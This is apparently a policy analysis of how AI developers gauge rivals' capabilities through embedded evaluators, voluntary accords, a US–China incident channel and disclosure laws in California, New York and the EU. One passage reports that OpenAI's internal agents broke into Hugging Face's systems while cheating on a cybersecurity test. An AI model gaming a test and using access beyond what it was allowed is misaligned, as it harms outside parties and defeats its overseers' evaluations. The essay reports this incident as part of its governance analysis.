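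The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939. Better information in 1942 might have changed the Manhattan Project, but by late 1944 it had a lot of momentum, and its leaders had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan. This supports correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals early. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development as one way to help companies cooperate.

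The comparison with AI companies is weak in several ways. Germany was a wartime enemy with no product on sale for the Allies to test, whereas an AI laboratory can test a rival's product on the day it comes out and hire the people who built it. A laboratory is therefore more likely to misjudge a competitor by months than by years. The Allies also feared that coming second would lose them the war, whereas a company that comes second can still do good business. The case is more relevant to internal models and secret government projects, which outsiders cannot test.

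### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, it proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

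Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo's business is doing such evaluations, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the timing supports it.

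Both companies have since made a start. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's independence is doubtful, because Anthropic pays for its work and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

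On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The agreements cover unreleased models, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

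METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be better placed than anyone else to compare their internal models. In principle, it could tell Anthropic whether its models are significantly ahead of OpenAI's without revealing any scores. But METR would presumably need OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI has little reason to help a competitor judge the gap between them.

Evaluators will become more important if companies slow their releases but not their research. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

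### Agreements between companies and governments

Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have a lot of control over what outsiders see and what the public learns. Each company therefore largely decides whether an auditor sees its internal models.

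Four days earlier, the US government had announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Either government could use the channel to warn the other of an accident caused by its own AI, perhaps even by an internal model. The channel would reveal little about how strong either side's best models are.

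Governments also act on beliefs about who is ahead. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous, but the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are probably less than a year behind. A delay that long could eliminate the US lead if China did not slow down too, which helps explain why Amodei also wants tighter limits on chip exports and distillation.

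### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so rivals do not see them.

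New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It broadly follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic backed both laws and a similar transparency bill in Illinois, SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei has since said that transparency is not enough and called for mandatory outside testing.

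The European Union's regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, can learn more about methods because the AI Act lets it ask a developer for a model's architecture, parameter count and training compute. The office must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers' duties under the Act mainly apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research can fall outside them. OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both the Californian and European requirements.

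| Measure | Who receives the information | Internal models | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Yes | Published findings |
| OpenAI's evaluators | METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce | Yes, under agreed terms | Published findings, with redactions |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator | Depends on the company | Whatever the company or auditor publishes |
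| US–China channel | The two governments | Possibly, after an incident | Probably nothing |
| California | The public and a state office | Yes, as risk summaries | Public reports only |
| New York, from 2027 | The public and a state office | Broadly as in California | Public reports only |
| European Union | The AI Office and, for some items, the public | Mostly not | Public summaries |

### Objections and replies

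Competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Companies that jointly delay their products or privately exchange plans could face a cartel case. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A shared auditor could solve part of the legal problem. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which one auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. The developers would not have to show each other their results, but their agreement to pause together would still pose a legal risk.

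Companies also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers criticise its reasoning in public but forbids them to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. This seems a fair compromise, because a reviewer can judge whether a model is dangerous without telling readers how to build it. The public then has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's funding and other business ties matter.

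Every extra person with access could leak something. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A few evaluators probably add little to the risk of leaks, since many employees already know as much and can leave for a competitor. Fear of dismissal could do more harm, because evaluators depend on staff being willing to talk to them.

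Better knowledge of rivals could also speed laboratories up, though the formal race models suggest that it can either speed them up or slow them down. The code reds at Google and OpenAI support the concern about speed, since both companies changed their priorities within weeks of a rival's success. But they were responding to products on the market, which they would have seen under any disclosure rule. Confidential reports to a regulator or evaluator should provoke much less of a reaction.

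Evaluators could make restraint easier. Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another and would lose little if another company broke its word. An evaluator who catches cheating early could increase that trust and limit the losses. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, which draws on 43 role-playing games, reports that deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. The safest approach may be for evaluators to confirm publicly that a company is keeping its promises, without revealing how capable its next model is. Anthropic would still not know whether it had a significant lead.
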